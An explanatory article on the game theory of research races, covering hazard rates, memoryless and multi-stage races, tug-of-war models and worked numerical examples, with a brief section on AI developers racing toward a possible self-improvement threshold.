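# R&amp;D races with chance discoveries and an unknown finish line

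## What is a research race, and what can be uncertain about its finish?

A research race, or R&D race, is a contest in which two or more competitors work toward the same discovery and the first to make it takes a prize. Economists began to model such contests with game theory around 1980, in papers by Loury and by Lee and Wilde. They mostly had patents in mind, so much of the literature uses the term "patent races". Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, describes the standard model, in which firms pursue the same new product or process and each chooses how much to spend in the hope of filing first and securing a dominant position in the market. The mathematics does not require a patent, so the competitors could also be university laboratories or governments, and the prize could be credit for a result.

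A well-known research race began in 1998, when Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to be first to sequence the human genome. Doraszelski (2003) recounts in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* that the public project responded by moving its target date from 2005 to 2003 and stepping up its pace. Less famous races are fairly common. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) estimated that 10–11% of all patents, and 16% of computing patents, were involved in races.

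The *prize* in a research race is what the winner gains from being first. In a winner-take-all race the loser gets nothing, but in milder versions the loser gets something smaller, for instance by imitating a discovery that a patent protects badly. *Effort*, or R&D intensity, is the rate at which a competitor spends on research, measured for example in dollars per month, and it can change during the race. The *leader* is the competitor with more progress, and the *follower* is the one with less.

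How much a laboratory should spend depends on what its rival spends, and the rival has the same problem. Economists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no competitor gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, and each can run slow at a cost of 10 or fast at a cost of 30. At equal speeds each wins half the time, while a fast laboratory beats a slow one three times in four. If both run slow, each expects 50 − 10 = 40. But either could switch to fast and expect 75 − 30 = 45, so this is not an equilibrium. If both run fast, each expects 50 − 30 = 20, and a laboratory that slowed down alone would expect 25 − 10 = 15. Both running fast is therefore the equilibrium, even though both laboratories would be better off if they both ran slow.

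A strategy can be a single choice of speed, a budget fixed on the first day, or a rule that ties spending to events, such as "double the budget if the rival pulls ahead". Castañeda (1993), in the survey *Market Structure and Innovation*, distinguishes early models, in which firms commit to their spending in advance, from later ones, in which they react as the race unfolds. Belleflamme agrees with critics that patent-race models are highly stylised, but replies that this is what makes models useful.

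### The hazard rate

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a discovery happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The condition that it has not happened yet matters. If a café starts with 1,000 glasses and one in ten of the surviving glasses breaks each month, it loses 100 in the first month, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. Breakages fall because fewer glasses remain, but the hazard rate for each surviving glass stays at 10% a month.

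For a discovery, write $P(t)$ for the probability that a laboratory has succeeded by time $t$. The hazard rate is the speed at which that probability rises, divided by the probability that the laboratory is still waiting:

$$h(t) = \frac{P'(t)}{1 - P(t)}$$

If the hazard rate is a constant, $\lambda$, the equation has a simple solution. The right-hand side is the rate at which the logarithm of $1 - P(t)$ falls, so $\ln(1 - P(t)) = -\lambda t$, and therefore

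$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

This is the *exponential distribution*. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, gives its average wait as $1/\lambda$. A hazard of 10% a month therefore means an expected wait of 10 months. The chance of success within a year is $1 - e^{-1.2}$, or about 70%. (One 10% draw at the end of each month gives nearly the same chance, 72%.) Waits vary widely around the average. Half of all such projects finish within seven months, and about one in eleven is still going after two years.

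The exponential distribution has an odd property, which mathematicians call memorylessness. Suppose a laboratory has worked for $s$ months and found nothing. Its chance of going another $t$ months without success is

$$\frac{e^{-\lambda (s+t)}}{e^{-\lambda s}} = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and $s$ has dropped out. After a barren year the expected wait is still 10 months, and the chance of success in the coming year is still 70%. The café glasses behave in the same way if all breakages are accidents, since a glass that has survived a year on the shelves is as likely to break tomorrow as one that came out of the box this morning. NIST offers the ticks of a Geiger counter as a natural example, and notes that no other distribution has a constant rate.

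Most people find it hard to accept that, with a constant hazard rate, a year of failed research doesn't change the chance of success in the next year. One person may feel that success is due because a year of work must have brought the laboratory closer. Another may conclude that success will never come because they doubt that the hazard was ever 10%. Either may be right, but a model with a known, constant hazard rate leaves out both accumulated progress and doubt about the rate.

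In the simplest races, a laboratory that doubles its effort doubles its hazard, which is its chance of finding the answer this month. If two laboratories' chances are independent, their hazards add. A laboratory with a hazard of 10% a month and a rival with 5% have a combined hazard of 15%, so the first discovery comes after 6.7 months on average, and the weaker laboratory makes it one time in three. Economists call this a *memoryless race*, one in which past research does not change today's chance of discovery. It is popular largely because it is easy to solve. Doraszelski objects that it makes everything a firm has learned irrelevant to what the firm does next.

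### Four things a competitor may not know

"We don't know when the discovery will come" can mean several different things, and the right reaction to the same news depends on which one is meant. Suppose laboratories A and B are both looking for a drug that treats a disease by blocking a particular protein.

Both laboratories might know the odds of a discovery but not when it will come. Their chemists know from many similar projects that a search of this size turns up a working compound at a rate of 10% a month. A year without a compound is therefore only bad luck, so A's directors should plan the second year exactly as they planned the first. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* gives a roughly similar real case, the race that the drug company Eli Lilly organised in the 1970s to develop synthetic human insulin. It had four stages, and the people involved thought each one was technically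 feasible but didn't know how long it would take.

Now suppose that nobody knows whether any molecule can block the protein. A's directors think it equally likely that their hazard is 10% a month and that it is zero, whatever they spend. This is an *unknown hazard rate*, and here failure carries information. A feasible project would go a whole year without success about 30% of the time, and an impossible one always would. By Bayes' rule, the directors' belief that the drug is possible should fall over that year from 50% to

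$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 23\%$$

and their estimate of the chance of success in the next month should fall from about 5% to about 2.3%. If they also learn that B has failed for a year with the same hazard, their belief that the drug is possible should drop to about 8%.

The difference between these two cases is easy to miss because a known, positive hazard rate already assumes that the discovery is feasible and will eventually be made. Hussain credits this observation to Choi (1991). His contrasting example is cold fusion. In 1989, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann claimed to have produced energy from nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other scientists rushed to reproduce the experiment, most of them failed, and research tapered off. These scientists are better described as unsure whether the discovery was possible than as unlucky in a race whose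 odds they knew.

In another case, the protein can certainly be blocked, and the chemists can reliably raise their compound's potency by one notch a month. They test each version, but they don't know how potent it must be for patients to get better. This is an *unknown finish line*, which means uncertainty about how much total progress the discovery requires. Suppose A's directors consider each of the first 20 notches equally likely to be the one that suffices. The chance of success in the first month is then one in 20, or 5%, about the same as in the previous case. After twelve failures, only eight notches remain, so the chance of success in the next month is one in eight, or 12.5%. A year of failures should therefore encourage A, although it should have discouraged A in the previous case, where A doubted the drug was possible.

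That conclusion assumes that 20 notches will be enough. Suppose A's directors had instead thought the finish was equally likely to be somewhere in the first 20 notches or at notch 200. At the start they would expect to need about 105 notches. After a year in which the laboratory climbs twelve notches without finding a cure, the distant finish looks more likely than before, and they should expect to need about 136 more. A description of the race therefore has to include what the competitors believe about where the finish might be, not only that it is unknown.

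The finish line in this example is also a *common finish line*, since the biology is the same for both laboratories. If B stands at notch 7 and hears that A has tried everything up to notch 12 without success, B learns that its own next five notches will not be enough. Under pure luck with known odds, B would learn nothing from A's failures. If every further notch had the same one-in-ten chance of being enough, A's record alone would look the same as a run of luck at 10% a month, and an observer could tell the two cases apart only by comparing both laboratories.

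Finally, A may understand the protein well but have no idea how far B has got. B may be a year behind, may have given up, or may already have a working drug and be about to patent it. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes how a company may fall behind without noticing because it cannot see its competitors' breakthroughs, or may keep spending on a project they have already found to be hopeless because it cannot see them quit. Secrecy also makes the other uncertainties worse, because A can learn from B's failures only if it hears about them.

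Castañeda's survey uses a coarser division, between "technical" uncertainty about the date of discovery and "market" uncertainty about what rivals are doing. Technical uncertainty includes luck, an unknown hazard rate and an unknown finish line. This division is good enough for many purposes, but it is little help in deciding how a laboratory should respond to a year of failure, because the right response is different for each of the three. Real projects usually involve a mixture of them, and part of the difficulty in applying any of these models is working out which one matters most.

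### The self-improvement threshold

AI developers already use AI systems to help build the next ones, and Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as racing to automate AI research. Some people expect this process to become self-sustaining at some point, but nobody knows where that point is. If reaching it first is very valuable, these companies are in a research race with an unknown finish line, or possibly none. They may also not know one another's positions. Perrigo (2026) calls the race "secretive" in the title of *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*.

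The *self-improvement threshold* is the level of capability at which AI systems would drive further AI progress at a self-sustaining, accelerating pace. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define the condition more exactly, by how much the pace of algorithmic improvement changes when algorithms get 1% better and the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. If the pace rises by more than 1%, growth speeds up by itself. If it rises by less, growth slows and fizzles out, and at exactly 1% it continues at a constant exponential rate.

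On this account Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Machines could take over all of AI research and progress could still slow, because good ideas become harder to find or because experiments run short of computing power or data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar condition from a different model. It also concludes that the threshold need not sit at a fixed level of capability, because it depends on the balance between the strength of the feedback and the rate at which research gets harder. The word "level" in the definition above is therefore shorthand. Developers could cross the threshold before any acceleration was visible, whereas a drug laboratory can tell when its patients recover. Developers could also fall back below the threshold later, as the remaining problems get harder.

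People dispute whether such a threshold exists and, separately, whether anyone is close to it. Naam (2026) makes a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Dean Ball (2026), in *Iron Makes Iron*, separates "weak" recursion, in which a technology is an input to making more of itself, as iron tools were for Iron Age smiths, from "strong" recursion, in which a technology plans and builds its own successor. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. Ball works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, and his argument is more about what is happening now than what could happen later. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a commentary from the more alarmed side, treats superintelligence in 2027 as a realistic possibility, but not one to take for granted. One reason it gives for the wide range of dates is that when growth compounds, a small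 error in estimating how fast it is accelerating becomes a large error in predicting when anything happens.

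## How hard do rivals work when past research does not count?

In a memoryless race, past research gives nobody a lead, so the only strategic question is how much to spend while rivals are spending too. Between 1979 and 1982, economists published several answers that seem at first to contradict one another. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) restates the main models in a single notation, which makes it fairly easy to see where the apparent contradictions come from.

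In that notation, a laboratory with effort $h$ has a hazard rate of $h$. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, at least beyond some point. In the examples below, effort costs $h^2/2$, so doubling the hazard rate quadruples the cost. The winner's prize is $W$, and everyone discounts future money at a rate $r$. The examples use $W = 1$, which could stand for a billion dollars, and $r = 0.1$, or 10% a year.

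### Paying for research in advance

In the model of Loury (1979), each firm chooses its effort once, on the first day, and pays the whole cost then. A firm that builds a specialised laboratory which nobody else would buy is in roughly this position. If the hazard rates of all the firms add up to $H$, a firm with effort $h$ expects a profit of

$$\frac{hW}{r + H} - \frac{h^2}{2}$$

The first term combines the firm's chance of being the winner, $h/H$, with a factor $H/(r+H)$ that allows for the wait.

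Loury proved that when more rivals join such a race, each firm puts in less effort in equilibrium. Each firm pays the full cost of its research at the start, so an extra rival doesn't reduce that cost but does reduce the firm's chance of winning the prize. The firms' combined effort still rises, so the discovery comes sooner on average.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, used much the same set-up. As Vickers explains, they simplified it by assuming that each firm ignores its own effect on the speed of the whole race, much as a small farmer ignores his effect on the price of wheat. They concluded that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society.

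### Paying as the race goes on

Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption. Their firms may pay a fixed fee to enter, but after that they pay for research continuously and stop as soon as anybody wins. Salaries work like this, while laboratory buildings mostly don't. Leaving out the entry fee, a firm's expected profit becomes

$$\frac{hW - h^2/2}{r + H}$$

This small change reverses Loury's result, so each firm works harder when more rivals join. The table gives the equilibrium in both models for the numbers above.

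| Number of rivals | Effort of each, paid in advance | Expected months to discovery | Effort of each, paid continuously | Expected months to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.70 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 9 | 0.81 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 6 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.95 | 1 |

Comparisons are meaningful mainly within a column, because $h^2/2$ is a single payment in Loury's model and an annual one in Lee and Wilde's. The table starts at two firms because Loury's result is about adding rivals to an existing race. With these numbers, a firm that pays in advance and has no rival would choose 0.40, so the first rival does make it work harder.

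The reversal happens because a firm that wins Lee and Wilde's race gives up the expected profit from continuing it. In a crowded race that expected profit is small, since a rival will probably win soon. The net gain from winning is therefore larger, so each firm spends more to win sooner. The higher spending also doesn't last as long, because a crowded race ends sooner.

Vickers thinks it is "somewhat misleading" to call the two results opposites, because one concerns a lump sum and the other a rate of spending. A firm can spend faster and still spend less in total. In the continuous-payment example, a firm expects to spend about 0.17 in total in a race between two firms and about 0.09 in a race between five, although it spends faster in the race between five. So in both models, a firm may spend less on research in total when it has more rivals.

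Which model is more realistic depends on the project. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, favours continuous payment, arguing that real firms can and would stop developing a product once a rival has patented it. Castañeda recommends Loury's version for projects where most of the cost is in buildings and sophisticated equipment. Most large projects need both equipment and staff. Vickers modelled both and found that spending on each could rise or fall as more firms join.

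### The two-firm race worked out

The continuous-payment race with two firms is simple enough to solve completely. The winner receives $W$ and the loser receives $B$, since the loser may also get something. One firm's effort is $h$ and its rival's is $k$.

While the race is on, the first firm collects $W$ at a rate $h$ and $B$ at a rate $k$, on average, and pays $h^2/2$ a year. The race ends at a rate $h + k$. The firm's expected profit, $V$, is its average net income per year divided by the sum of the discount rate and the rate at which that income stops:

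$$V = \frac{hW + kB - h^2/2}{r + h + k}$$

Now suppose the firm considers a little more effort. Each extra unit of hazard rate brings in $W$ when it succeeds, but success also ends the race, and with it the expected profit $V$ from carrying on. The extra unit costs $h$, which is the slope of $h^2/2$. The firm should therefore raise its effort until

$$h = W - V$$

In equilibrium the two identical firms choose the same effort. Putting $k = h$ into the formula for $V$, and $V$ into the condition above, gives the quadratic equation $3h^2 - 2(W - B - r)h - 2rW = 0$. Its positive solution is

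$$h = \frac{(W - B - r) + \sqrt{(W - B - r)^2 + 6rW}}{3}$$

With $W = 1$, $B = 0$ and $r = 0.1$, each firm chooses an effort of about 0.70. If the prize is a billion dollars, each spends 242 million dollars a year, and the discovery takes less than nine months on average. A firm with no rival would choose an effort of 0.36, spend 64 million dollars a year and expect to wait nearly three years.

Part of this difference arises because two laboratories are more likely than one to find something soon. A fairer comparison is with two firms that agree to run both laboratories to maximise their joint profit. They would each choose an effort of 0.27 and spend 36 million dollars a year, and they would expect the discovery after 22 months. Each firm's expected profit would be 365 million dollars, compared with 304 million in the race. Competition reduces profits so much that the rivals' combined expected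 profit, 608 million dollars, is lower than the 642 million that one firm could expect with no rival.

### Why the rivals spend too much

When one firm makes the discovery, the other loses its chance of the prize, but neither firm counts this loss when deciding how hard to work. Under the agreement, each firm's expected profit from carrying on is 0.365. A firm that thinks only of itself values a success at $1 - 0.365 = 0.635$, because it gains the prize but gives up that expected profit. For the two firms together, a success is worth only $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$, because the other firm loses its expected profit too. An effort of 0.27 is therefore best for the pair, but each firm is tempted to work harder.

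If one firm secretly broke the agreement, its best effort would be 0.57, which would raise its expected profit from $365 million to $434 million. The other firm's best reply to 0.57 is 0.67, the first firm's best reply to that is 0.69, and the two soon settle at 0.70. Both firms are then worse off than under the agreement.

Firms make less effort when the loser's payoff is larger. If the loser can imitate the discovery and earn half as much as the winner, so that $B = 0.5$, effort falls to 0.42. If it can earn just as much as the winner, effort falls to 0.23, which is too little instead of too much. The firms would do better together at 0.40 each, but neither considers how its own success would benefit the other. Reinganum reached similar conclusions with any number of firms. Rewarding imitators reduces every firm's effort, and in some cases it also means that adding rivals reduces each firm's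 effort. The firms still make some effort even when copying pays as well as inventing, because none can be sure that a rival will ever produce something to copy.

A loser may also end up worse off than if there had been no race, for instance because the new product destroys its existing business. With $B = -0.5$, each firm chooses an effort of 1.0 and its expected profit is exactly zero, so the race uses up the whole value of the prize. Neither firm can escape by quitting, because it would still suffer the loss when its rival succeeded.

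All of this concerns what is best for the firms. The public may gain much more from a discovery than the inventor does, in which case a race that wastes the firms' money could still be too slow for society. In the winner-take-all example, an effort of 0.70 in each laboratory would be right for society if the discovery were worth about 5.5 times as much to society as to the winner. The race is too fast if the multiple is lower and too slow if it is higher. The claim that races cause over-investment is therefore more secure when judged by the competitors' interests than by society's.

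Economists have mostly studied whether R&D races are socially efficient by assuming that the winner captures the full social value, so that they can isolate the effect of competition. Castañeda's survey compares races where firms pay for research in advance with races where they pay continuously, assuming that firms enter freely until no expected profit is left. Too many firms enter in both cases, but each firm works less than would be efficient when it pays in advance and more when it pays continuously.

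There is less agreement about whether races lead firms to choose projects that are too risky. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that firms in a market may do research too quickly but take too few risks. Castañeda reports a model by Judd (1986) in which firms invest too much in risky projects.

In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz allowed each firm to run several projects at once. They found that the total amount of research didn't depend on the number of firms and was less than society would want. Castañeda argues that this shortfall depends on leaving time out of the model, which lets several projects succeed together, so that the successful firms compete away one another's profits. When Castañeda added time and gave the prize to the first success, the number of firms still made no difference, but firms spent the efficient amount on each project and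 ran too many projects.

### Why effort does not change during the race

In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, firms fix their effort on the first day, which might explain why effort doesn't respond to later events in the race. Reinganum tested this by letting each firm vary its effort with the date and with the knowledge every firm had accumulated. Firms could have responded to a rival's large stock of knowledge by giving up or working harder, but in equilibrium their effort depended only on the date. Reinganum attributes this to the memoryless property and warns that the result does not carry over to other probability distributions. A companion paper of 1981 deals with firms that share their findings.

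Effort did rise over time in Reinganum's model, but for reasons that have little to do with rivalry. The prize was worth the same in today's money whenever a firm won it, while firms discounted their research costs, so research became cheaper relative to the prize. Vickers calls this difference in discounting a "curious asymmetry" and shows that if firms discount the prize and the costs alike, and the race has no final date, effort is constant and equal to the effort in Lee and Wilde's much simpler model.

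Vickers explains that effort stays constant because, if nobody has made the discovery by tomorrow, the rivals will face the same prize, costs and chances as they do today. Their best level of effort will therefore stay the same until someone wins.

This argument fails if the race has a final date, because tomorrow's race is then a day shorter than today's. Reinganum included a final date, partly for mathematical reasons, and suggested that it might be when firms decide the discovery is impossible and stop trying. In the two-firm example, with prize and costs discounted alike, each firm's effort stays close to 0.70 while the deadline is far away. It rises to about 0.72 two years before the deadline, 0.77 one year before, and 1.0 at the deadline, even though the firms are no closer to the discovery than when they started. Effort rises because $h = W - V$ and the expected profit from carrying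 on, $V$, falls to zero as time runs out, so a firm forgoes less by succeeding now.

### Is it a race at all?

Suppose one laboratory has worked for ten years and another opened this morning. If they spend the same amount today, in a memoryless model they have the same chance of making the discovery today and the same chance of winning overall. One laboratory may have a permanent advantage, such as cheaper research or more to gain from the prize, but past work can't put either laboratory ahead. Vickers concludes that such models do not really describe races, because in a real race a competitor's past effort counts. Castañeda notes that Fudenberg and Tirole called even Reinganum's model static, although its firms can change their effort at any moment.

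Vickers also objects that the models treat rivals' luck as independent, when laboratories that follow the same approach tend to succeed or fail together. If their luck is perfectly correlated, whichever laboratory works even slightly harder is certain to win. Vickers found that when rivals' luck is more correlated and firms can enter freely, fewer firms take part but each works harder, because a small advantage in effort is more likely to decide the outcome.

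These are serious objections if the aim is to predict how a laboratory will react when a rival pulls ahead. For that, economists need models in which the discovery takes several stages or a firm's knowledge improves its chances. The memoryless race is more useful for isolating the effect of rivalry itself, which a more realistic model would mix with several others. In the two-firm example, the gap between 0.27 and 0.70 comes entirely from each firm's failure to count the other's loss, because there is no leader defending its position or follower trying to catch up.

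Its simplicity also makes the memoryless race convenient in larger models, and Vickers uses it that way despite the criticisms. Hunt (2001), in *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation*, models an endless series of such races to study how demanding a patent office should be. Firms in each race hold their effort constant until someone makes a discovery. Hunt notes that some well-known models of economic growth have a similar equilibrium. He also notes that the previous winner would work less hard in the next race, because part of its new prize would only replace profits it already earns.

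Some discoveries seem to be roughly memoryless. A theorem may depend on one trick, or a new antibiotic on one lucky soil sample, and failed attempts then leave little of use. The assumption fits much less well when the work takes many steps that build on one another, as in sequencing the human genome.

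## When does effort rise as the finish gets closer?

In a memoryless race neither laboratory can be ahead, so neither has a reason to change its effort as the race goes on. The easiest way to make past work count is a *multi-stage race*, which splits the discovery into several breakthroughs that each laboratory must make in order. Each breakthrough still arrives by chance, at a hazard rate equal to the laboratory's current effort, but the laboratory keeps every breakthrough it has made.

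As Doraszelski points out, a firm's past unsuccessful work on its current stage still has no effect on how hard it works now. If the firms can see each other's results, each needs to know only how many breakthroughs it and its rival have left to choose its effort. Economists call these two numbers the *state variables* of the race.

### A race with two breakthroughs

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, added one intermediate breakthrough to Lee and Wilde's race, in which two or more firms pay for research continuously. They limited the race to two firms and made both stages equally hard. The intermediate result earns nothing on its own, and each firm sees immediately when the other has reached it. They thought hidden progress would be more realistic but harder to analyse, because each firm would have to keep revising its beliefs about the other.

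The value of a breakthrough depends on the race that follows it, so Grossman and Shapiro work backward from the finish. This example uses the numbers from the one-breakthrough race: a prize $W$ of 1 (a billion dollars), a discount rate $r$ of 10% a year, and effort $h$ that costs $h^2/2$ a year.

When both firms have one breakthrough left, the race is the same as Lee and Wilde's, so each firm chooses an effort of 0.70 and expects a profit of $V_{\text{level}} = 0.304$.

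Now suppose only one firm has made the first breakthrough. The leader's effort is $a$ and the follower's is $b$. The leader wins the prize at a rate $a$, but at a rate $b$ the follower catches up, and both then expect $V_{\text{level}}$. Their expected profits are therefore

$$V_{\text{lead}} = \frac{aW + bV_{\text{level}} - a^2/2}{r + a + b} \qquad V_{\text{behind}} = \frac{bV_{\text{level}} - b^2/2}{r + a + b}$$

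As before, each firm sets its effort equal to its gain from a success, so $a = W - V_{\text{lead}}$ and $b = V_{\text{level}} - V_{\text{behind}}$. The leader's effort is then 0.47 and the follower's is 0.25.

At the start, a success makes a firm the leader, and its rival's success makes it the follower. The same calculation, with $V_{\text{lead}}$ and $V_{\text{behind}}$ in place of the prizes, gives each firm an effort of 0.35.

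| Position | Effort | Spending per year | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm at the start | 0.35 | $62 million | $180 million |
| Leader, after one breakthrough | 0.47 | $110 million | $531 million |
| Follower | 0.25 | $31 million | $55 million |
| Each firm, if the follower catches up | 0.70 | $242 million | $304 million |

The first breakthrough comes after about 17 months on average. The leader then finishes before the follower catches up in about two-thirds of races. In the rest, the follower catches up, and the two firms spend a combined $484 million a year for about nine months until one wins. Overall, the firm that makes the first breakthrough wins 83% of the time.

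### Which results are general

Grossman and Shapiro proved that some features of this example hold for any prize and discount rate, provided that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last and the follower stays in the race. The leader always works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. Two level firms also work harder when both have made the first breakthrough than when neither has.

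The leader speeds up when its rival draws level because it now has more to gain from winning. Its expected profit falls from 0.531 to 0.304, so winning at once would add 0.696 rather than 0.469. The follower speeds up because its next success would now win the prize. While it was behind, one success could only earn it an even chance in an expensive race, a position worth 0.304. Economists call the follower's lower effort while behind the *discouragement effect*.

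The first breakthrough's effect on each firm's effort is less clear. A firm with no rival would raise its effort from 0.27 to 0.36 after its first breakthrough, because the prize is nearer and the firm discounts it less. A leader has the same reason to speed up, but its rival's discouragement slightly reduces the effort it chooses. If the follower had kept its effort at 0.35, the leader would have chosen 0.49. Because the follower drops to 0.25, the leader chooses 0.47.

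The follower also has reasons both to speed up and to slow down. It has less to gain than before, but a faster leader reduces its expected profit from waiting, which makes an immediate success more valuable. When Grossman and Shapiro solved the race by computer for a wide range of prizes, costs and discount rates, they never found a follower that sped up. Leaders that still had an active rival usually did, except in some cases where extra effort was cheap. But Grossman and Shapiro also constructed a case with only two possible speeds in which the follower accelerates along with the leader, so the usual pattern isn't guaranteed.

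These results assume that the follower stays in the race. If each firm must also pay $40 million a year to keep its laboratory open, trying to catch up is no longer worth the cost, and the follower drops out as soon as its rival makes the first breakthrough. Each firm works at 0.45 before that breakthrough, and the leader continues alone at 0.44. Total effort therefore falls by about half as the finish gets closer, almost entirely because the follower has left.

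The leader could also sell its breakthrough to the follower. In the original example, giving up the lead would cost the leader $227 million in expected profit, while catching up would be worth $249 million to the follower. Both would gain from a sale at any price in between because the follower would not have to repeat the leader's work, even though the sale would start the most expensive phase of the race. With the $40 million fixed cost, a sale would no longer pay, because the firms' combined profit would be higher with one laboratory closed.

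### Longer races

The same method works for any number of breakthroughs, although each extra one adds cases to solve. The next table extends the example to three breakthroughs and gives one firm's effort in every position. The lower right corner shows the race with two breakthroughs.

| Breakthroughs the firm has left | Rival has 3 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 1 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
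| 2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In each column, a firm works harder as it gets closer to its own finish. In each row, where its distance from the finish is fixed, it works hardest when its rival is level. A firm with three breakthroughs left cuts its effort by three-quarters as its rival moves from level to two ahead. A firm with one left nearly doubles its effort if a rival that was two behind catches up.

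Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied a race of this kind with any number of stages and no discounting. They found that the leader spends more than the follower and that both speed up as the gap closes, but their abstract claims these patterns only "under certain conditions". Castañeda explains that the proof covers positions in which the leader has at most two stages to go, so the patterns are less certain early in a long race. Castañeda was disappointed that the extra mathematics yielded little beyond these results, and so used the simpler model. In experiments with human players, Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that effort was highest when players were tied. An earlier test, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the Harris–Vickers model only limited support.

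A discouraged follower may be able to try something different. Kenneth Judd modelled a multi-stage race in which each firm divides its spending between safe projects, which move it part of the way to the finish, and risky ones, which either take it straight there or achieve nothing. According to Castañeda, the leader spends more than the follower on both. When a rival advances, a firm spends more on risky projects, but its spending on safe ones may go up or down. Total spending could therefore rise in response to a rival's success, and Judd (2003), in *Closed-loop equilibrium in a multi-stage innovation race*, describes such reactions as ambiguous in general.

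Judd's firms can choose any level of spending on each type of project, which makes the race too hard to solve directly. Judd instead starts from a race with no prize, in which no firm spends anything, and calculates how behaviour changes when the prize becomes slightly larger than zero. Grossman and Shapiro thought this limited the model's applicability. It is an odd basis for predictions about very valuable discoveries, since the fear of losing a large prize drives much of the rivals' effort in the other models.

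Followers also favor risk in other models. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, which has two stages and two firms, the follower is more likely to take a riskier path even when a safer one needs the same effort on average. *Two Ways to the Top* gives firms a choice between a standard method, which costs a follower more the further behind it is, and a "crazy" method, which is less likely to work but costs the same at any distance. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method, and a single success puts it in the lead. A follower that spends little may therefore have a better chance of winning than its spending suggests, if an unlikely idea could take it past the leader.

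### The tug-of-war

In a multi-stage race, each success brings a firm closer to the finish and leaves its rival where it was. In a *tug-of-war*, the only state variable is the gap between the firms. One firm's success cancels the other's, and a firm wins when its lead is large enough, so the contest could in principle go on for ever. Two software companies might be in a tug-of-war if each keeps improving its product and customers will all move to whichever gets three versions ahead.

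This was Harris and Vickers's principal model, and their results for it are clearer. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, which models progress as continuous and allows one competitor to be stronger than the other, finds a similar discouragement effect in the cases it solves exactly.

In the next table's example, a firm needs a lead of three to win, and the prize and costs are the same as before. Harris and Vickers assumed that firms do not discount the future, so the table compares that case with a discount rate of 10%.

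| Current lead | Leader's effort, no discounting | Follower's effort, no discounting | Leader's effort, 10% discounting | Follower's effort, 10% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (level) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Two | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Whether the leader works harder near the finish depends on how much it dislikes waiting for the prize. Without discounting, it doesn't mind waiting, so its only reason to hurry is the danger that the follower will recover. By the time the leader is one success away from winning, the follower has almost given up, so the leader halves its effort. With a discount rate of 10%, the leader works harder with each step, although the follower is even more discouraged. In both cases, the two firms' combined effort is highest when they are level.

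Luck also matters in Harris and Vickers's model, because a firm that works harder than its rival can still lose the next step. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) removes this luck. It models a tug-of-war as a series of battles in which the competitor that spends more always wins the battle, and neither side recovers what it spent.

Suppose two equally strong competitors start level, the first to lead by two battles wins a prize of 1, each battle takes a year, and money a year from now is worth 90% as much as money today. If one falls behind, winning the next battle would only bring it back to level. But when they are level, they compete so hard that neither expects any profit. The follower therefore gains nothing by catching up, so it spends nothing, and the leader wins the second battle without having to spend anything.

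The first battle decides who gets the prize, so winning it is worth the prize's full present value, 0.81, to each competitor. If one competitor's spending were predictable, its rival would either spend slightly more or spend nothing. In equilibrium, each therefore picks an amount at random between zero and 0.81. Together they spend 0.81 on average in the first battle and nothing afterwards.

Konrad and Kovenock proved that when competitors differ in strength or starting position, effort always concentrates on at most two neighbouring positions, which they call "tipping states", and is negligible elsewhere. Where these positions lie depends on each side's strength, patience and distance from victory. A contest that starts just to one side of them may therefore end with almost no effort.

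Doraszelski describes a similar result in multi-stage races where luck plays no part in firms' progress. In those races, the slightest lead makes the other firm quit at once. In the model with luck, a follower keeps working because the leader may be unlucky. How much a follower is discouraged therefore depends heavily on how reliably effort produces progress. Few research projects are as predictable as Konrad and Kovenock's battles, so a complete collapse of effort is probably an extreme case.

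### When the patterns fail

Effort rises near the finish in these models partly because the whole prize is awarded there. If a government adds a $300 million bonus for whichever firm makes the first of two breakthroughs, each firm's effort at the start rises from 0.35 to 0.55. Once a firm has won the bonus, the leader works at 0.47 and the follower at 0.25, the same as without the bonus. With the bonus, effort therefore falls after the first breakthrough and rises again only if the follower catches up.

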